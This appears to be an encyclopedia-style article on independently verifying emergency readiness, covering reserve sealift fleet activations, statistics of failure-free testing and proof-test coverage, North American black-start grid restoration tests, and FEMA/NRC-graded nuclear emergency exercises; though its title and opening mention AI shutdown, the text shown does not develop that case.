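# Independent Verification of Emergency Readiness: Witnessed Tests, Audits and the Case of AI Shutdown

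## How anyone can know that an emergency system will work

Emergency readiness is the ability of a system or an organisation to do a particular job when something has gone badly wrong, such as starting a generator after a hospital loses power or sending a reserve fleet to sea. Operators usually vouch for their own readiness. In independent verification, someone who does not answer to the operator checks that claim by watching a test, examining records or calculating what the system would do. Regulators and auditors have long done this for nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and armed forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same question of readiness, which is whether a developer could stop a model on every machine running it and keep it stopped.

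Emergency systems are hard to check because they almost always stand idle. A driver who uses the brakes every day notices when they weaken, but a fire pump can seize in January without anyone knowing until a test in June or a fire in November. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of such a hidden fault keeps rising until the fault is revealed and repaired. Engineers call the chance that a standby system fails when it is needed its *probability of failure on demand*.

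Organisations pose the same problem in a less clear-cut form. In *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, Jackson (2008) asked how certain a country should be that its response systems will "deliver when called upon", and proposed measuring preparedness as a kind of reliability. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010) still found it difficult to know how well prepared a response system is for a large disaster.

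### The parts of a readiness claim

A readiness claim is a statement that a named system or organisation would perform a named emergency function, within a stated time and under stated conditions. It also has a scope, such as one generator or all of them, or one site or the whole company. If any of these parts is vague, a failure can be counted as a pass.

In September 2019 US Transportation Command, which moves the armed forces' equipment, tested America's reserve cargo fleet by activating 33 of 61 government-owned ships at once. It was the largest such test in the command's history, according to Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019). The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) reports that 27 of the 33 ships, or 82%, were ready for sea within five days, just above the target of 80%.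 Six of those 27 had defects that would have delayed an immediate mission. The result therefore depends on the definition of readiness: the fleet met its target for being ready for sea, but only 21 of the 33 ships, or 64%, were ready to carry out a mission.

The pass mark mattered too. An earlier count by the shipping news site gCaptain gave 23 of 28 ships, also 82%, which fell short of the 85% goal. The site added that the test conditions did not cover long-term operation and crewing, or sailing in waters that an enemy contests. After a later activation, gCaptain's *Turbo Activation Ready Set Sealift* noted that the scope was limited as well. The command had not called up every ship of any class, so each ship at sea had an idle ship of the same class that could lend parts and perhaps crew. That help would not be available in a war that needed the whole fleet.

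### Evidence, from paper to the real event

The least direct evidence is a review of documents. An examiner compares plans, maintenance logs and training records with a written standard. This is an audit, which may also include samples or a test. Documents can show that a plan has no owner or that two steps contradict each other, but not whether the pump works or the log is accurate. A good review also examines how a plan could fail. Jackson and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, mapped a planned response to a chlorine release, listed what could go wrong at each step, and assessed how likely and how severe each failure would be. They estimated the likelihoods from after-action reports, which agencies write after exercises and incidents. They also separated failures that end a response from those that only weaken it, a difference that a pass-or-fail result doesn't show.

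A component test operates one part, such as a breaker, a battery or a software module. It does not check the connections between parts or reveal faults that affect several parts at once. Sometimes, though, engineers can test only one component. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) report in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that hardware for only one component was available for statistical testing of the computerised protection systems at two British nuclear stations, Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C. Their method for such cases makes the worst-case assumption that software faults in different components coincide. If a system has three different channels and needs two of them, and each channel has passed 1,000 tests, the method credits the system with 2,000 tests rather than 3,000, because a shared fault in any two channels would defeat it. Hardware failures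 need a separate estimate.

In a simulation, engineers feed artificial events to the real equipment or to a model of it. They can run thousands of trials of accidents that nobody would stage, but a simulation cannot reveal anything the modellers left out. Aircraft makers use a related method when they calculate how fast passengers could leave a cabin instead of timing people as they do it.

An exercise puts people through a scripted emergency. It shows whether they know their roles and can make decisions in time. But much of the equipment may never run, and because the emergency is scripted, the participants face a problem that someone has already understood.

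A live test operates the real system, but operators limit it to protect the service they provide. A grid company may start a single power station without outside electricity but not use it to restore a dead grid. Chemical plants similarly limit tests of the valves that shut off a pipeline. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe the partial stroke test, in which the valve moves perhaps 15 or 20% of the way towards closed and then returns. This may show that the valve is not stuck without interrupting production, but it cannot show that the valve would close fully and hold. Full closure often means stopping the plant, which costs money and carries its own risks, so plants run this more revealing test less often.

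The most direct evidence of whether an emergency system works is how it performs in a real emergency. But real emergencies are rare, no two are alike, and operators tend to change their systems afterwards. The records can also be unclear. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers the case where assessors cannot tell which kinds of failure a log contains. It proposes working out the confidence that each possible reading of the log would support and claiming only the lowest.

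### Who checks, and with how much notice

Operators know their systems best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Customers want the system to work but may lack the means to examine it closely. Third-party verifiers, such as regulators and hired auditors, are neither operators nor customers. Any of these groups can audit a system or attend a test, but engineers call a test *witnessed*, in the useful sense, only when the observer does not answer to the party being tested. British nuclear regulation requires this kind of separation. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the Office for Nuclear Regulation wants evidence that the supplier built the system well, and then further independent checks to build confidence in the finished system.

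All three roles appear in the Defense Department Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020), which examined American reserve ships. Contractors ran the ships and reported on their readiness. The Military Sealift Command relied on those reports because its officials believed that the captains were best placed to judge. The audit found that the command had misreported the readiness of its 15 ships in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, and that it had no procedure for comparing inspection reports with the contractors' defect reports. Contractors for another 35 ships, owned by the Department of Transportation, used different definitions of "available". One of these ships was recorded as available for 99 days despite a defect that would have made it unavailable under the command's criteria.

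The auditors found this by comparing one set of records with another, without needing a ship to sail. They were only partly independent, since they belonged to the same department as the command, though not to the fleet. They also could not make anyone act. Transportation Command formally agreed with the recommendations, but the inspector general judged some of its answers too vague and left those items unresolved.

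An operator with a month's warning can repair known faults and roster its best crew, so an announced test shows what the organisation can do at its best. An unannounced test comes closer to showing how it performs on an ordinary day. The sealift series has been a no-notice exercise since 1994, according to the military's media service DVIDS, which adds that these exercises typically involve only a few ships. Unannounced tests are expensive and disruptive, so operators often limit their scope.

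### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that a system has passed every test so far. Let *q* be its unknown chance of failing on any one demand. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which so good a run would occur only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If the failure probability were any higher, the clean record would be too unlikely to believe. Bishop and Povyakalo give the general formula for safety software, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same expression for small trials in which no patient suffers harm.

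At 95% confidence, one successful test shows only that the chance of failure is below 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Ten successes without a failure lower that bound to about 26%, and 59 lower it to about 5%. An organisation that tests once a year would therefore need 59 years of unbroken success to support a claim of 95% reliability from tests alone. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes almost 3,000 tests without a failure. At Sizewell B, engineers put the final version of the protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in a thousand demands at 99% confidence. That stricter level requires about 4,600.

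A generator that has started ten times out of ten may well be far more reliable than the 74% bound, but ten starts cannot prove it. Assessors who have other grounds for trust, such as a sound design, can include them through Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier belief with new data. The danger is that the conclusion rests entirely on the earlier belief. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a conservative version of the method. The assessor commits to a few statements, such as a degree of confidence that the system already meets its engineering goal, and the calculation then uses the most pessimistic belief consistent with them.

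The formula also depends on how the tests were run. Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions set by IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The tests must have the same mix of situations as real use, they must be independent of one another with respect to the cause of failure, and there must be a reliable way to notice a failure. The standard also requires more than 100 test cases without a failure, so ten annual drills are too few to meet it.

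Reactor protection software can come close to meeting these conditions. It normally resets after each reactor trip, so every test begins from the same state, and the right answer is nearly always to shut the reactor down. If a test fails, engineers correct the software and restart the count from zero. By contrast, when the same crew performs a drill every spring in mild weather, ten passes may be little more evidence than one, and they give no information about a winter night with half the staff away. For software, dependence between tests may matter less than this suggests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds, for the failure-free testing it models, that an assessor who doubts independence and reasons conservatively can reach nearly the same conclusion as one who assumes it. That eases the second condition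 but not the first, because repeating the same tests does not add the hard cases they leave out.

### The failures that no test reaches

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes two quantities that safety engineers call "probability of failure on demand". The zero-failure bound assumes that the chance of failure is the same for every demand, which suits software. Hardware decays between tests, so engineers usually want the average chance, over time, of finding it broken.

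The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives the average chance that a component is broken. Suppose the component develops hidden faults at a rate of λ a year, and engineers test it every *T* years and repair any faults they find. The chance that it is broken is zero just after a test, rises roughly in a straight line to λ*T*, and returns to zero at the next test. A graph of this chance over many years is a sawtooth with an average height of λ*T*/2. The calculation leaves out the time that repairs take.

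It also assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a perfect test takes place under the same conditions as a real demand, reveals every hidden fault, introduces none, and is followed by repairs that leave the component as good as new. Real tests fall short for practical reasons, several of which appear in HSE's guidance. Some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, cannot be reused after a test. Other tests would expose workers to pressure or toxic material, and sometimes the test method cannot detect the fault.

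*Test coverage*, written *C*, is the share of possible failures that a given test would reveal. The rest stay hidden until a full test, a replacement or an emergency. If a full test or a replacement comes every *L* years, the average becomes

*C*·λ*T*/2 + (1 − *C*)·λ*L*/2.

For example, a component might develop one hidden fault every 50 years on average (λ = 0.02 per year). Engineers test it every year, using a test that detects 70% of possible failures, and replace it after 20 years. The faults that the test detects add 0.7 × 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.007 to the average probability that the component will fail when needed. The faults it misses add 0.3 × 0.02 × 20/2 = 0.06. The total is 0.067, or about one failure in 15 demands, and nine-tenths of it comes from the missed faults. If the engineers had assumed that the test was perfect, they would have calculated 0.01.

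Testing more often barely helps. Monthly tests would lower the total only to about 0.061, while a full test every ten years would lower it to 0.037. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows the same pattern for a shutdown valve, using invented but plausible failure rates. A full test every four years gives an average of 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months cuts that to 0.015, but running the partial test every hour would only cut it to 0.014.

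Rausand and Lundteigen note that some operators add partial tests in order to put off the full ones, which saves money but keeps the calculated risk the same rather than lowering it. That calculation depends on the coverage, *C*, which a trade article by Merten (2025), in *Safety*, calls a factor that people often misunderstand or overlook. Manufacturers may suggest a figure for their own equipment, but Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, warn that it may need checking against the actual test conditions. Failure rates are also uncertain, and The 61508 Association says that a factor of three in either direction is not unusual.

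A backup helps less than squaring the average chance of finding one device broken would suggest. If engineers test two identical devices on the same day, both are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test. The average chance of finding both broken is then λ²*T*²/3, a third more than the square of the single-device average. Staggering the tests removes this increase. It also helps engineers catch shared faults earlier, because a fault in one device is a reason to check the other for it immediately.

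A component can pass every test and still have a fault that the tests cannot detect. In the worked example, the annual test has about a 1.4% chance of finding a fault in a given year, so the component has roughly a three-in-four chance of passing all 20 tests before it is replaced. By then, the chance that it has a fault the test cannot detect has grown to about 11%, and the 20 passes do not lower that figure.

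## Black-start tests on the North American grid

Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any. After a blackout, operators therefore begin with the few stations that can start without outside power. Starting a station this way is called a *black start*. Many of these stations sell electricity on ordinary days, but their crews almost never start them without grid power except in a test.

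The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for those tests as part of the reliability standards it sets for the United States and much of Canada. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NERC's work in the United States.

### How a dark grid comes back

Restoration begins with the black-start unit, which is often a hydroelectric turbine or a gas turbine with a small diesel generator to start it. The crew starts the unit and sets its controls to hold a constant frequency as the load changes. Many generators normally share that task, but after a blackout one unit does it alone. In FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a transmission company reports trouble with plants whose operators were unfamiliar with running a unit this way.

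Operators then send the unit's power along a *cranking path*, a chain of lines and transformers that they have isolated from the rest of the grid. It leads to a larger plant, the *next-start unit*. A transformer that has been off can draw several times its rated current when connected, because magnetism left in its core adds to the new field. That surge can overwhelm a small generator. Long lines with no load push the voltage too high. The next plant's pumps and fans are also hard to start, since some of their motors are as large as 10,000 horsepower.

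Once the second plant is running, operators reconnect customers in blocks. They need some load early to control voltage and keep generators above their minimum output. But after a long outage, heaters and refrigerators all come on together, so each block draws more than usual. If operators connect too much at once, the frequency falls, generators trip, and they have to start again.

Crews in different places do this at the same time, creating separate live areas, called *islands*. To join two islands, operators match their voltage and frequency, line up the two alternating currents, and close a breaker between them. FERC's 2016 review of restoration plans, written with NERC, warns that a failed attempt to join large islands could black out both. When the islands belong to different companies, a *reliability coordinator*, which oversees the grid across a wide area, directs the work. Some of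 the nine companies in the review had set targets of 7 to 16 hours for restoring their systems, assuming that almost everything would go to plan. Most of the nine had seen longer times in simulations.

### What the standard requires

NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, known by its number, EOP-005-3, has separate requirements for checking the restoration plan and the machines.

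Under Requirement R6, each transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage lines in an area, must verify at least once every five years that its plan "accomplishes its intended function". It can do this by analysing real events, running simulations or testing. The work must show that the black-start units can supply the cranking paths and the first loads. It must also show that the generators can keep voltage and frequency within limits, and identify the loads needed to do this. An operator can meet R6 without energising any equipment. The standard's example of evidence is the output of a power-flow program, which calculates voltages and currents across a network.

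These simulations vary in quality. FERC's 2018 review of black-start resources describes steady-state studies, which check voltages and power flows after each switching step, and dynamic studies, which follow what happens in the moments after a switch closes or a large motor starts. Some companies measured the next plant's motors one by one, while others estimated them with a formula. The difference matters most when the black-start unit is small compared with the motors it has to start. In one electricity market, the market operator ran its own studies, compared them with the transmission companies' results, and used the more cautious assumption wherever they differed. This gave the companies' calculations an outside check but did not test the equipment.

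Under Requirement R7, each black-start unit must undergo a test at least once every three calendar years. The crew must start the unit with no support from the grid, or show that it can keep running when cut off from the grid. The unit must then energise a *bus*, the conductor that links generators and lines at a station. If that is impossible during the test, the tester may affirm that the unit could do it, for example by checking that power reaches the relay that closes the breaker. The standard requires the transmission operator to set a minimum duration for each test. Some companies in the 2016 review required the unit to run stably for 10 to 30 minutes, and some required it to be ready to serve customers within three hours.

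A unit tested once every three years would need about three decades to complete ten successful tests, which are too few to prove high reliability. The 2016 reviewers acknowledged that three years could seem too long, but said that each test takes a lot of planning among several companies and has to be done when demand is low. Some companies still tested every year.

The reliability coordinator must also approve each restoration plan. NERC's *System Restoration Coordination* (EOP-006-3) gives it 30 days to do so or to reject the plan with reasons. It must decide whether the plan is "coordinated and compatible" with its own plan and those of the other transmission operators in its area. This review can reveal that two companies are counting on the same line, but it does not show that either plan would work. The coordinator must also hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year,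 and must ask every company named in the plans to take part at least once every two years.

A plan can also stay approved after the conditions it was based on have changed. The 2016 reviewers noted that a company could change its plan and not verify the new version for up to five years, and they recommended an earlier check after significant changes. They also wanted companies to update plans affected by long but temporary outages. EOP-005-3, the later version of the standard, keeps the five-year interval without requiring an earlier check, and it requires revised plans only for permanent changes to the grid.

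### Who sees the test

Under EOP-005-3, the company that operates the black-start plant performs the test and keeps the record. The record must include the unit's name, the date and duration of the test, the unit's start-up time, and any requirement it did not meet. The transmission operator sets the test but does not have to attend. If the transmission operator or the reliability coordinator asks for the results, the plant operator has 30 days to send them.

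Auditors are the last to check a black-start test. In the United States they work for NERC or one of its six regional bodies, and the standard lists only documents as evidence for them to review. These are the dated test results and proof, such as an e-mail receipt, that the plant operator sent those results to anyone who asked. The operator must keep the results for the current set of test requirements and for one earlier set.

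The compulsory test therefore needs no outside witness. The plant operator runs it, times it and writes it up, and an outsider may read the file later. An auditor can tell from the file that a test is overdue or that a unit started too slowly, but probably not that the crew had left an outside power supply connected. The transmission operator has good reason to look more closely, since its own plan depends on the unit. The standard allows it to send an observer but doesn't require it to.

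Longer tests are more likely to have outside observers. According to the 2018 review, when companies energise a whole cranking path, the transmission operator typically asks the reliability coordinator for approval, and in some regions the coordinator monitors the entire test. The coordinator does not answer to the plant operator, so in those regions the test is witnessed. Field crews at substations also report to the control room at each step. The reviewers added that shorter tests do not need this much monitoring.

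### Testing beyond the first station

For the 2016 review, staff from FERC, NERC and the regional bodies read the plans and simulations of nine companies and watched some of their drills. They judged the plans mostly thorough but found that the compulsory test shows only that a unit works, not that it could energise the equipment needed in a real blackout. An independent expert panel convened by NERC had already recommended a test under the conditions expected in an actual black start. Under EOP-005-3, the test still goes no further than energising a bus.

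Some of the nine voluntarily went further. They isolated a cranking path, started the black-start unit, and energised the path as far as the next plant. They then started that plant's motors, connected its generator, and began to supply load. This also tested whether the staff of two power stations and a control room could work together. The reviewers liked the method but recommended more study before anyone made it compulsory, because in some places it would cut off customers.

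The nine participants in the 2018 review were volunteers. The reviewers sought companies that seemed competent in the subject, including some that had already run expanded tests, so the findings probably describe the better-prepared part of the industry. The review reports that participants had enough black-start units, but this finding relies on the companies' own verification. The review also does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot compare a company's claims with its later performance.

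One company's expanded tests revealed a problem that a test ending at the bus could not have. In the first expanded test, its gas turbine, which generated at 13.8 kilovolts, could not energise a large transformer on the path to the next plant. In later tests the crew lowered the turbine's voltage to about 4 kilovolts, which kept the surge within the turbine's limits. They energised the whole path at that level, waited a few minutes, and then raised the voltage to normal. Even the expanded test stopped one breaker short of the next plant's motors, because that plant's owner feared damage and would not agree to go further.

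South Australia had a similar problem during a real emergency. After its grid went dark on 28 September 2016, a black-start unit started but failed to energise the next plant because a breaker between them tripped and the crew could not close it again. Earlier tests had included the right equipment but had not revealed the fault, because crews had used a different switching order. According to the 2018 review's summary of the investigation, crews in those tests had closed the breakers before starting the unit, so the voltage rose gradually in the next plant's transformers. On the day of the blackout, they brought the unit up to full voltage before connecting it, which caused a large surge.

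### Cold weather and fuel

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri caused widespread power cuts in Texas. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the official inquiry identified cases where black-start units "were rendered unavailable during the storm". Staff from FERC, NERC and the regional bodies then examined black-start readiness in Texas, using documents from and interviews with nine electricity and gas companies, and published their report in December 2023.

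By then Texas required more than the continental standard. Each black-start unit had to pass a basic starting test every year. Every three years it had to energise a transmission line and carry load, and every five years it had to start the largest motor the next plant needed while controlling voltage and frequency. But most of the units ran on gas, and the simulations used to show that Texas had enough of them assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout a blackout.

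The reviewers found problems with individual units too. One plant operator could not start its black-start unit without electricity from a utility, although it could draw that power from more than one grid. Another could run its unit on oil but had to start it on gas, so the oil would not help if the gas had stopped. The Texas grid operator did not yet require units to prove that they could start on their backup fuel, though it planned to. Some companies had already made changes after Uri. One had decided to start its unit on oil before a cold spell, because its gas supply was usually cut in emergencies. Another had added two or three tests a year and included newly hired staff in them.

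The next large storm, Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, affected a much wider area. More than 150 units designated for black start had outages across the eastern United States. Together they could generate about 19,000 megawatts, and 119 of them burned gas. These figures come from NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a study carried out with FERC staff. Grid operators cut off more than 5,400 megawatts of demand and kept the rest of the system running, so the storm did not test a restoration of the whole grid.

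The 150 units failed or lost output while the grid was still live, so these were not failed black starts. The study does not compare this number with the total number of black-start units, so it gives no failure rate. In a blackout, some units might have had a better gas supply because other customers would have stopped using gas, but the equipment that keeps a plant from freezing would also have lost power. The study found no clear criteria in restoration plans for how long a unit could stand idle below freezing before it needed extra protection. Elliott does show that one storm can disable many black-start units at once, which separate tests in mild weather would not reveal.

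The 2025 study relied on surveys of companies across the eastern and western grids. Of the 79 that answered a question about fuel, 42% lacked firm contracts for its supply, its transport or both. Only a few of the units that could start on a second fuel had done so in a test. Several companies assumed that gas would still be available early in a restoration, but the study found no analysis to support this. Some pipelines have compressors that need grid electricity, so the power plants on those pipelines depend for their fuel on the grid they are supposed to restart.

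Backup fuel and communications had similar weaknesses. Only three of the 11 reliability coordinators required units to hold a minimum amount of backup fuel, enough to run for 12 to 16 hours. That leaves little margin if restoration takes longer than the 7 to 16 hours estimated in 2016 and nobody can deliver more fuel. Plants mostly contacted their backup-fuel suppliers by e-mail and landline, which may fail in a large blackout. Only one unit reported a satellite link to the suppliers of its main fuel.

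### The case for wider live tests

The 2018 reviewers considered making expanded tests compulsory but decided against it. Companies told them that isolating a path can mean cutting off homes or factories, and that businesses might demand compensation. Owners of the next plant to be started risk damaging their equipment and may receive no payment for taking part. Emissions permits also limit testing. One company could run its gas units for only about two hours per test each year, and needed regulators' permission to repeat a failed test. Several participants feared that a mandate would lead owners to withdraw from black-start service, leaving fewer units to restart the grid.

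These costs are serious, but the people who described them would also have to pay them. Texas is a partial counterexample, because its five-year test involves the next plant but requires the unit to start only that plant's largest motor. Over time, fewer units have applied to the Texas grid operator for black-start contracts, which is consistent with the companies' warning. But testing may not be the cause, since the 2018 review also cited plant retirements and poor compensation as problems for black-start service.

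Companies can reduce the burden by testing a path while its lines are already out of service for maintenance, or by choosing a path where other lines will keep customers supplied. One regional grid operator requires black-start owners to sign agreements to cooperate on tests with the owners of the next plants to be started. Tests are easiest when the two plants are close together. According to the Texas study, however, neighbouring plants may depend on the same gas pipeline, so the pairs that are easiest to test may also be the most likely to fail together.

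Longer tests would mainly find electrical faults like the one in South Australia. They would be less likely to reveal the fuel and weather problems seen in Uri and Elliott, since a crew can energise an entire cranking path on a mild day with plenty of gas. Starting the unit on its backup fuel, in cold weather and with every outside power supply disconnected, would be a better test for those problems. One Texas plant operator already tests on backup fuel with outside power removed. Such a test uses fuel and hours allowed under the emissions permit, but it need not interrupt customers' supply. The case for requiring it for dual-fuel units is therefore stronger than the case for making every unit energise its whole path.

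The 2025 study recommends that companies consider regular starts on backup fuel, in extreme cold where possible. It accepts a discussion exercise where a winter test is impractical, although this cannot show whether the oil has thickened in the tank. The Elliott inquiry had also asked whether unannounced tests would improve reliability, but none of the study's nine recommendations calls for them. NYSRC's *Worksheet for RRS Response to Black Start Study Recommendations* (2026), a draft from the New York State Reliability Council, asks for written responses to each recommendation, covering existing rules, remaining gaps and the actions needed.

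## Nuclear emergency exercises graded by two US agencies

A black-start crew in the United States can pass its compulsory test without an outsider watching, but federal evaluators watch emergency exercises at nuclear plants. Every two years, each plant's owner and the surrounding state and local governments rehearse a radiation emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, judges the owner, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges the governments. If the NRC loses confidence in their ability to protect the public, it can shut the reactor down.

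### Why a licence depends on emergency plans

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Over the next few days, officials gave conflicting advice about whether people nearby should leave. A presidential commission investigated, and that December President Jimmy Carter responded to its recommendations by giving FEMA the lead in emergency planning outside plant boundaries. The two agencies recorded his decision in a 1993 agreement, now an appendix to the federal regulations in eCFR's *Fee for Services in Support, Review and Approval* (1991).

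In 1980, Congress made emergency planning a condition of a nuclear plant's operating licence. According to FEMA's *Federal Assistance for Offsite Radiological Emergency Preparedness and Planning* (2025), the law requires the NRC to determine, before issuing the licence, that a state or local plan meets standards developed with FEMA. If no such plan exists, the NRC may accept a state, local or company plan that gives reasonable assurance that running the plant would not endanger the public.

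*Reasonable assurance* is also the standard for plans already in force. FEMA asks whether there is "reasonable assurance that appropriate protective measures can be taken offsite" in a radiation emergency. The standard has no numerical threshold, such as a maximum probability of failure. FEMA instead uses its professional judgment, considering plans, staff, training, equipment and exercises. It also asks each state to certify in a yearly letter that its preparations are up to date, and FEMA staff may verify the letter's contents during visits.

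FEMA and the NRC do not answer to the organisations they grade, so the exercises count as witnessed. But FEMA also trains state and local officials and advises them on their plans, so it is partly grading the results of its own work. Plant owners pay for FEMA's exercise work through compulsory fees, but they cannot look for a more lenient evaluator the way a company hiring an auditor can.

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, will go through the same process before its planned restart in 2027. The plant's owner, the state and five nearby counties face a graded exercise in February, according to Mon Valley Independent's *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026).

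### The exercise at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, close to the Maryland border. Its most recent graded exercise took place on 28 April 2026 and covered the area within ten miles of the plant.

Before each exercise, the participants meet to develop a scenario and negotiate an *extent-of-play agreement*, which lists the organisations taking part, the facilities they will use, and how they will demonstrate each task. Both federal agencies review the arrangements. The agreement lets evaluators prepare, but it also lets the people being evaluated help decide what the evaluation covers.

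Maryland officials ran their part of the exercise from the state's emergency operations centre, working with Pennsylvania and two Maryland counties. Maryland Department of Emergency Management's *Maryland Strengthens Nuclear Emergency Preparedness through PBEX 2026 Exercise* (2026) describes a scenario that ended in a simulated release of radiation. As the scenario developed, participants practised measures to protect residents.

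They demonstrated other tasks on separate days. The week before, ambulance crews and two hospitals had practised treating and decontaminating patients, and one county had held an evening drill on cleaning contaminated vehicles. The day after the main exercise, staff opened reception centres at two high schools and went through the procedures for evacuating schools. Spreading the work out makes it easier for volunteers to attend and for evaluators to see everything, but it doesn't show whether the same counties could do all these things at once. Federal rules also don't require the public to take part, so the exercise could not show how many residents would follow instructions.

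NRC inspectors observe the owner's staff at the plant. They now follow *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), an NRC inspection procedure that took effect on 1 July, two months after the Peach Bottom exercise. The procedure allows 80 to 85 hours for each inspection, much of it for preparation and review. Inspectors observe from a simulated control room, the centres that direct repairs and give technical advice, and the facility that manages the wider response.

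Inspectors concentrate on four staff tasks: deciding how serious the emergency is, notifying the authorities, estimating the radiation dose people might receive, and recommending protective measures such as evacuation. Staff have 15 minutes after declaring an emergency to tell the authorities its level. Inspectors also time how long each emergency centre takes to become ready, and compare the result with the owner's plan.

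Crews simulate much of the repair work because they cannot operate equipment in a running plant. A worker may show where the protective clothing is and explain how to wear it instead of putting it on. The exercise therefore tests decisions and communication more thoroughly than valves, pumps or physical endurance.

Inspectors watch for help that participants would not have in a real accident. An exercise controller who prompts a participant can hide a weakness, so the NRC may count the prompted task as a failure. Inspectors also look for participants who received information before they had "earned" it by taking the right reading or asking the right question. Inspectors have to avoid gathering where staff are about to make an important decision, since their presence could warn the staff.

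### The owner's critique

After the exercise, the plant's owner must identify its own mistakes. Staff in each emergency centre first assess their own performance, and managers then combine the results into a formal critique. Inspectors may attend these sessions unless the owner asks them not to.

The inspectors keep their own list of weaknesses and must not reveal it, even when the owner's draft critique agrees with it. The critique is complete only when staff have presented their conclusions to senior managers and recorded the managers' questions and comments. The inspectors then compare their list with the critique. If the owner missed a weakness or judged it too leniently, they check the facts and consider whether the critique itself was deficient.

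Unlike an ordinary drill, this tests whether the owner can recognise a failure without an outsider pointing it out. A manager who wants to omit an embarrassing mistake cannot know whether an inspector saw it. The method still depends on the scenario, because a fault that the exercise never triggers will appear on neither list.

Inspectors also review weaknesses from earlier exercises. If one has returned, they examine whether the owner's correction worked. Under the procedure, inspectors should not treat a single repeated mistake as proof that the owner cannot correct its problems. They should be equally cautious about a single success, which may come from "one well-drilled team" and be little evidence of how other crews would perform.

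The NRC can require another exercise if the first did not give enough evidence that the staff had kept their key skills. This can happen because the staff performed poorly, the scenario never called for those skills, or a breach of secrecy spoiled the test. Inspectors must discuss the possibility of another exercise with their own managers before they raise it with the owner.

The public may not be able to tell from the NRC's first statement that something went wrong in an exercise. If the exercise succeeds, the inspection team can announce that it was adequate. If it fails, or if the team has not yet decided, the procedure offers the same wording, that the team "was unable to conclude its review". The inspectors also do not announce possible findings about the owner's critique at the meeting where they make this statement. Anyone who wants to know more has to wait for the inspection report.

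### What happens when someone fails

FEMA grades each state and local organisation on its performance, and it divides the problems it finds into three classes:

- A *Level 1 finding* is a failure of performance serious enough that it could lead FEMA to withdraw its conclusion of reasonable assurance. FEMA used to call this a deficiency.
- A *Level 2 finding* is a failure of performance that would not by itself endanger public health and safety. The older name was an "area requiring corrective action".
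- A *planning issue* is a fault in the written plan or procedures, even if the people followed them correctly.

An organisation can often correct a mistake by repeating the task. In a 2011 exercise at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, FEMA identified eight areas requiring corrective action, and the organisations responsible successfully repeated the tasks for all eight. FEMA's *After Action Report/Improvement Plan* for the exercise also lists seven planning issues, five of which remained open, but no deficiencies, the most serious class of finding.

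A successful second attempt shows that people can do a task once someone has told them what they did wrong, but in an accident the first attempt is the one that matters. An estimate of how the organisations would have performed in an accident should therefore count all eight mistakes, including those removed from the list of open problems. FEMA's conclusion about adequacy instead concerns whether the organisations can protect the public now that they have corrected the faults.

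The 1993 agreement set a timetable for the most serious findings. FEMA would notify the state and the NRC within 10 days of the exercise, and the NRC would assess progress about 60 days after that notice. The organisation was supposed to correct the problem within 120 days, through another exercise if necessary. The agencies have since replaced the agreement, and the current FEMA and NRC *Memorandum of Understanding* leaves the details of how FEMA reaches its findings to FEMA policy.

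A reactor does not automatically lose its licence when a county fails an exercise. FEMA must first decide that the plans or preparations no longer provide reasonable assurance, and begin withdrawing its approval. The NRC then reviews FEMA's decision and makes its own. If it agrees that the public lacks adequate protection, it notifies the plant's owner and starts a separate 120-day period for correcting the problem. If the problem remains after that, the NRC decides whether to shut the reactor down or take other enforcement action. It may act sooner.

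Few results come close to that point. FEMA's *After Action Report/Improvement Plan* for Peach Bottom's 2016 exercise records no Level 1 findings and no planning issues. FEMA's 2010 *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station After Action Report/Improvement Plan* found Maryland's preparations adequate and reported that an area requiring correction from an earlier exercise had been resolved.

After the 2026 exercise, Maryland's emergency department announced that it had met all the graded criteria, according to FEMA's preliminary findings. This was the department's own account, and it did not cover Pennsylvania or the plant's owner. FEMA's full evaluation was due to reach the NRC within 90 days. Before the exercise, Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2026) had reported that the final report would be available to the public after about 120 days,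 or around the end of August.

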